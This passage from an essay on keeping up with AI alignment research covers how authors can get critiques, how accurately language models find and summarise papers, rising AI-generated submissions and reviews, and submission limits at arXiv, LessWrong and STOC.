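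### Private criticism and the supply of critics

Public records leave out much of the criticism authors receive, such as comments on invitation-only drafts. Shah also gave feedback directly to authors whose papers he thought promising. He estimated that publishing those comments would have taken perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have been writing for readers with very different backgrounds and holding himself to a higher standard.

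This is a reasonable choice for the critic and may be just as good for the author, but readers of the finished paper can't tell whether an expert examined it, or which objections the author answered and which the author ignored.

Private feedback also depends on whom an author knows. Some people told Farquhar there was no problem, because alignment researchers were already good at sending their work to peers and getting comments on the forum. He thought this unlikely, since authors prefer sympathetic readers and giving good feedback is hard work. A newcomer without contacts also has to find someone to ask.

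The difficulty of getting useful criticism also predates 2026. Readers were already complaining about sparse comments in about 2018, when the field produced a few dozen papers a year. Shah's complaint that forum comments rarely engaged with the details did not depend on the number of posts. Commenters also kept returning to some disagreements that long efforts had failed to resolve. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months in total debating them with various people, and thought the main obstacle was finding a way of arguing that would make progress.

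A larger field also has more potential critics. If each of the 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted for 2025 had received two or three careful reviews, at 20 hours a review, the reviewing would have taken about 64,000 hours, or the full working time of 36 people. McAleese's list of safety organisations had 620 full-time equivalents that year, so this would have been about 6% of their time. If these conferences accept 20 to 30% of submissions, reviewing the rejected ones as carefully would raise the share to between 19% and 29%.

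The 20-hour figure is a guess, but the result suggests that the field has enough people to do the reviewing. The editors of the Alignment Journal think researchers should spend between none and a quarter of their working hours on it. Most safety papers also come from authors outside McAleese's list, who could help. At the journal's planned rate of $3,000 a paper, reviewing the accepted papers would cost about $3.8 million.

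It is hard to find a suitable person willing to spend hours criticising a particular paper. Only a few people may be able to check a proof in Kosoy's notation, and they have their own research to do. Several hundred more specialists in attacks on chatbots would not help to check that proof. The number of possible critics may therefore have risen a great deal for popular empirical topics but hardly at all for unusual theoretical ones.

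### How an author can get a serious critique

An author should first decide what kind of answer would be useful. A reader who is asked "Any thoughts?" may say whether the whole subject matters. A busy reader who knows the method can answer "Does the conclusion on page six still follow if the two models were trained on different data?" in ten minutes, without reading the rest of the paper.

The author should state the central claim precisely enough that it could be wrong, and say what result would refute it. For dense theoretical work, an opening page in ordinary language, with one worked example, may decide whether anyone keeps reading. The reader who forgot Kosoy's post had wanted that kind of help. For an experiment, the equivalent is code that runs, the data, and a note of the time and money needed to reproduce the main result.

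It is better to ask two or three specific people for criticism than to make a general appeal. At least one should know the methods well, and at least one should doubt that the approach will work. An author without contacts can write to people whose papers the work criticises or builds on, since they have a reason to care whether it is right. It is best to send a draft, because the author can still change the experiment.

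Paying for a review can help researchers who can't get useful criticism from friends. The ODYSSEY rates of $200 to $400 per review are a rough guide to what to offer, and a grant application can include the cost. If other people will rely on a claim, part of that budget would be better spent paying someone to repeat the main experiment from the written description, without the author's help. If that person gets a different result, the description or the claim needs work.

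The choice of outlet depends on the kind of criticism the author wants. A forum post is quick and may reach someone unexpected. A conference provides several reviewers who are used to judging experiments but may not be experts on the topic. The Alignment Journal is slower than a forum and accepts only certain work, but it looks for reviewers with the right background and pays them. An author can use more than one outlet, starting with the forum, if the journal or conference allows it.

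If a post gets no response, the author can ask again after a few weeks, preferably with a narrower question. This is worth doing even though many authors worry that it looks like self-promotion, because a reader may have meant to reply and forgotten, and the author can't tell from silence whether the idea is any good.

An author who receives useful criticism in private can publish it, with the critic's permission, in a short appendix that lists the main objections, the changes made in response and any remaining disagreements. The critic then only has to check a few paragraphs, and later readers can see what someone has already examined.

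## Having AI systems read, write and review

A person has limited time to read, so a program that reads much faster might make it possible again to keep up with the whole literature. Language models would have to be good at finding the relevant papers, sorting them, summarising them and judging whether their claims hold. The same models help people write papers, which makes the literature larger.

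### Finding papers

Researchers easily overlook earlier work that uses different words from their own, as happened with polysemantic neurons. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi et al., 2026) tested six models on searches where this is likely. A program rewrote each of 476 recent, influential computer science papers as a description of the problem, without the solution. A model then searched only the literature from more than three months before the paper came out, and submitted up to ten results. *INSPIRE* compared these with the earlier work that the paper had cited and built on.

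| Model | Share of the earlier papers found | Problems with at least one found | Problems with at least three found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 72.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.5% | 60.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.2% | 55.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.0% | 52.1% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.2% | 40.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Base | 7.1% | 35.7% | 4.2% |

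Most of the losses came at the start. Depending on the model, searches found no relevant papers for 17% to 56% of the problems. Searching more was not enough to fix this, since Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 35 searches and other calls per problem, while Claude Opus 5 averaged only 21.

These scores probably understate how useful the models are. Models got no credit for finding a good paper that the real authors had not cited, and a human expert wouldn't reproduce somebody else's reference list either. Newer models may also do better, and Ding and colleagues doubled the weakest model's main score by training it on searches reconstructed with hindsight.

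Still, a model finding no earlier work on an idea is weak evidence that the idea is new. The models look more useful for someone who needs only a starting point. The best one found at least one relevant paper for nearly three-quarters of the problems, and a reader can follow the citations from there.

### Sorting and summarising

Models sort papers well when the categories are clear. In Silva's check, two models agreed on nearly every paper at the first screening, but less often on whether safety was central to a paper.

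Summaries are harder to evaluate. *AstaBench* (2025) includes a test in which an agent builds a table comparing several papers, and *PaperArena* (2025) tests agents on research questions about AI conference papers. Such tests help in choosing a model, but they don't measure how often the entries in a particular alignment database are wrong.

Tools for searching alignment papers differ in what they return. The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a summary, tags, the authors and the year for each paper. Its main advantage over an ordinary search engine is that a user can look for every paper that uses a certain technique or offers a certain kind of dataset. The trader who built it used it to find datasets for a project on removing political bias from a Chinese model. *The Guardrail* returns a sentence or two based on the abstract. Another tool, a chatbot,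 retrieves passages from the Alignment Research Dataset and writes an answer from them.

The trader gave no error rate for Claude's summaries. About 70% of the entries came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the rest from the more expensive Opus 4.6, because the trader switched models to save money after learning how many papers there were. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and computing needs, but the trader advised readers not to "put too much stock" in the scores.

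### Estimating the error rate yourself

A reader can measure the accuracy of such a database in two or three working days:

1. Decide what counts as an error. A wrong author or a dead link is a minor error. A summary that gives the wrong main claim, or drops a condition the claim depends on, is a serious one.
2. Number the entries and use a random number generator to choose 50. Keep the difficult ones, because replacing them with easier papers would make the database look better than it is.
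3. Open each paper and write down its main claim in one sentence before looking at the machine's summary, which might otherwise influence your reading.
4. Compare the two and count the serious errors. If possible, ask someone else to judge the doubtful cases.
5. Calculate a 95% interval for the error rate.

For the last step, the Wilson interval works well with small numbers. If there are x errors in n entries and p = x ÷ n, its two ends are

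[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

Suppose three of the 50 summaries have serious errors. The observed error rate is 6%, with an interval from about 2% to 16%, which in a database of 4,000 papers would mean between roughly 80 and 650 bad summaries. Finding 12 errors in 200 entries would give the same rate but narrow the interval to between 3.5% and 10%. If none of the 50 had errors, a rate of up to 7% would still be plausible.

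Checking 50 entries at twenty minutes a paper takes about 17 hours. The result covers only existing entries, not missing papers. It also depends on the checker, who may misunderstand a paper in an unfamiliar subfield after twenty minutes and attribute the mistake to the machine.

### How much AI adds to the literature

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two years to double again, to 40,363. arXiv's Spinout FAQ gives a much lower average of 24,000 a month, which must describe an earlier period. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section, where most alignment preprints appear, grew more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

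Boboris, writing for arXiv, says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. *SnapJudge* (2026) ran a detector on one random proof from each of a sample of arXiv papers and flagged 17.6% of the proofs from August 2026 as AI-generated. False alarms can't explain this, because the same detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from three years before ChatGPT existed. But some people may have worked out a proof by hand and asked a model to write it up, so the figure doesn't show how many of the proofs AI came up with.

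Detectors also differ in how well they identify text that a person and a model wrote together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares two detectors that each identified about 72% of fully machine-written text on a standard test. On mixed text, one identified 94% and the other 34%. Any estimate of "AI-written papers" therefore depends heavily on the detector used.

None of these figures is specific to alignment. The closest comes from Pangram, which ran the AI-text detector it sells on submissions to ICLR 2026, one of the main conferences for safety papers, and found that 9% were more than half AI-written. Someone could get a figure for alignment by copying the method of *The rising tide pt1* (2026), which applied Pangram's detector to about a fifth of each month's quantum physics abstracts on arXiv. The papers in Silva's count would be a suitable sample. This would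 still miss unpublished research that AI agents do inside companies.

ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026. If they make up the same share of ICLR's 2027 submissions, there are about 5,000 of them, nearly as many items as a quick full-time reader can cover in a year.

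Machine-written forum posts waste readers' time even if nobody votes for them. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* is a complaint by a user of the effective altruism movement's discussion site who browsed the full daily list of 15 to 20 posts. Most had long, vague titles, and just reading the titles made the user want to leave. If a new user's post was long, complicated and had no votes, it was usually AI-generated. Readers who give up on the full list see only what others have already voted for, so good work by unknown authors becomes harder to discover.

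### Limits on what people may submit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total. The server still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

One month is too short to judge how well the limit works, but large groups can get around it. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It should work better against someone who produces papers alone with a model.

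arXiv's year-long suspension for unchecked AI output targets carelessness instead of volume. It requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or, in an example 404 Media quotes, a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. A careful author can also delete such traces without checking anything else.

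LessWrong now requires authors to put AI output in labelled blocks. The rule covers a person's own text if a model has substantially rewritten it, but not light edits, code or ideas that came from research with a model. The site automatically rejects posts, even from established users, if the text outside the blocks scores too high on an AI detector. First-time writers may not use AI text at all, according to *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*.

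The moderators' reason is that a post is a kind of testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author should not have to answer that a model wrote the sentence. Neel Nanda objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI the same way. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose and edits the result, and feared that several popular posts written with AI help would have needed the label, which readers might take as a sign of slop. The moderators replied that Nanda's posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. But they refused to let authors just declare that they stood behind every word, because even experienced users had often been wrong about this.

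STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has gone further. For 2027 it allows each author at most five submissions, all of them public and under the authors' names. Its organisers were worried about authors who use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or the solution, so they require each paper to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

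Submissions rose despite the limit, though without it there might have been even more. The STOC list has 1,665 submissions, while the 2025 and 2026 conferences had about 800 each. The organisers' wording could also mean 800 for the two together, but their forecast of 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 suggests 800 each, because the lower figure is 800 plus the 50% growth at a similar conference.

STOC's call also pushed papers onto arXiv by requiring authors to submit every paper there before the 2 November deadline. The requirement could account for up to 4% of arXiv's October total. An author with five new papers would have needed co-authors to submit some of them.

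Some of this extra work is good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, notes that papers done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. Limits on the number of submissions keep out good papers along with bad ones, while the video tests whether at least one person understands the result. Watching every STOC video once would take reviewers about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. An alignment conference could adopt the same rule, but a fluent talk is weaker evidence that an experiment is sound, because the main risk there may be a bug in the code.

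### AI-written reviews

The general AI conference AAAI gave its 2026 submissions AI-generated reviews in an official trial, then surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents found the AI reviews useful on the whole and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions for further research, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). They also said the AI misread some equations and tables, had trouble telling important problems from minor ones, and wrote reviews that were too long.

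This comparison relies on opinions, and authors may not notice when a confident objection is wrong. A stronger test would plant known errors in papers and count how many each kind of reviewer found. Still, the AI reviews did better on details, which forum commenters tend to skip, than on judging what mattered, which suggests a useful division of work in alignment. But they also misread equations, so a model may be unreliable for checking a theoretical paper that no human has had time to review.

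Authors can also get this kind of criticism before they submit a paper. STOC offered authors automated feedback for its 2026 conference, and promised not to store their papers or use them for training.

Many reviewers already use AI outside any official trial. Pangram classed 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as involving AI in some way. The 20,000 submissions received just under four reviews each on average. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about three in five papers had at least one and about one in five had two or more. When two AI-generated reviews raise the same objection, the author may mistake this for agreement between two people.

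### Whether machine reading replaces a human reader

The best argument that machine reading can help is the time it could save. A 150-word summary takes about 36 seconds to read, so summaries of all 1,282 papers in Silva's 2025 count would take about 13 hours. Someone with one day a week to read could learn the main claim of each paper in less than two weeks, provided the summaries were right.

According to the earlier formula for reading speed, this lets such a reader keep up for almost five more years if the literature continues to grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, or about three more years if it triples every year, as ICLR's submissions just did.

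A model can also read papers for their relevance to a particular project. The trader designed the Claude database so that an AI could read all the entries at once and pick out the papers worth a closer look. One commenter suggested grouping the papers by similarity of meaning and having a model describe each group, which might reveal that two communities were studying the same thing under different names.

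Avasthi argues that arXiv is wrong to limit the amount of science to what its volunteer moderators have time to handle. With AI tools, a researcher can go from a question to a result in days instead of months, and this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. But judging results is the slow part. If people produce results ten times as fast and check them at the old speed, most of the literature will be claims that nobody has judged.

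A summary on demand also covers only what someone thought to ask about. Shah's subscribers found ideas they weren't looking for, and could assume that colleagues had seen the same issue of the newsletter. Two researchers who each ask an assistant about their own projects may get good answers but still have little in common to discuss. A weekly AI-written digest for everyone would restore some of that common ground, but it would also revive Shah's worry about information cascades, because readers would all be relying on the same model as they once relied on him.

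An AI system's mistakes about papers are more serious if other systems make the same ones. Suppose three researchers each use an assistant that misstates 6% of papers. If the mistakes are unrelated, all three researchers will be misled about only one paper in about 4,600. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, they will all be misled about one in 17. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text. Asking a second company's model is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace having a person read the paper.

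If the people on McAleese's list had divided up Silva's 2025 papers and each carefully read two or three, every paper would have had at least one independent human reader who could correct the machine's summary. This would have taken each person six to nine hours a year.
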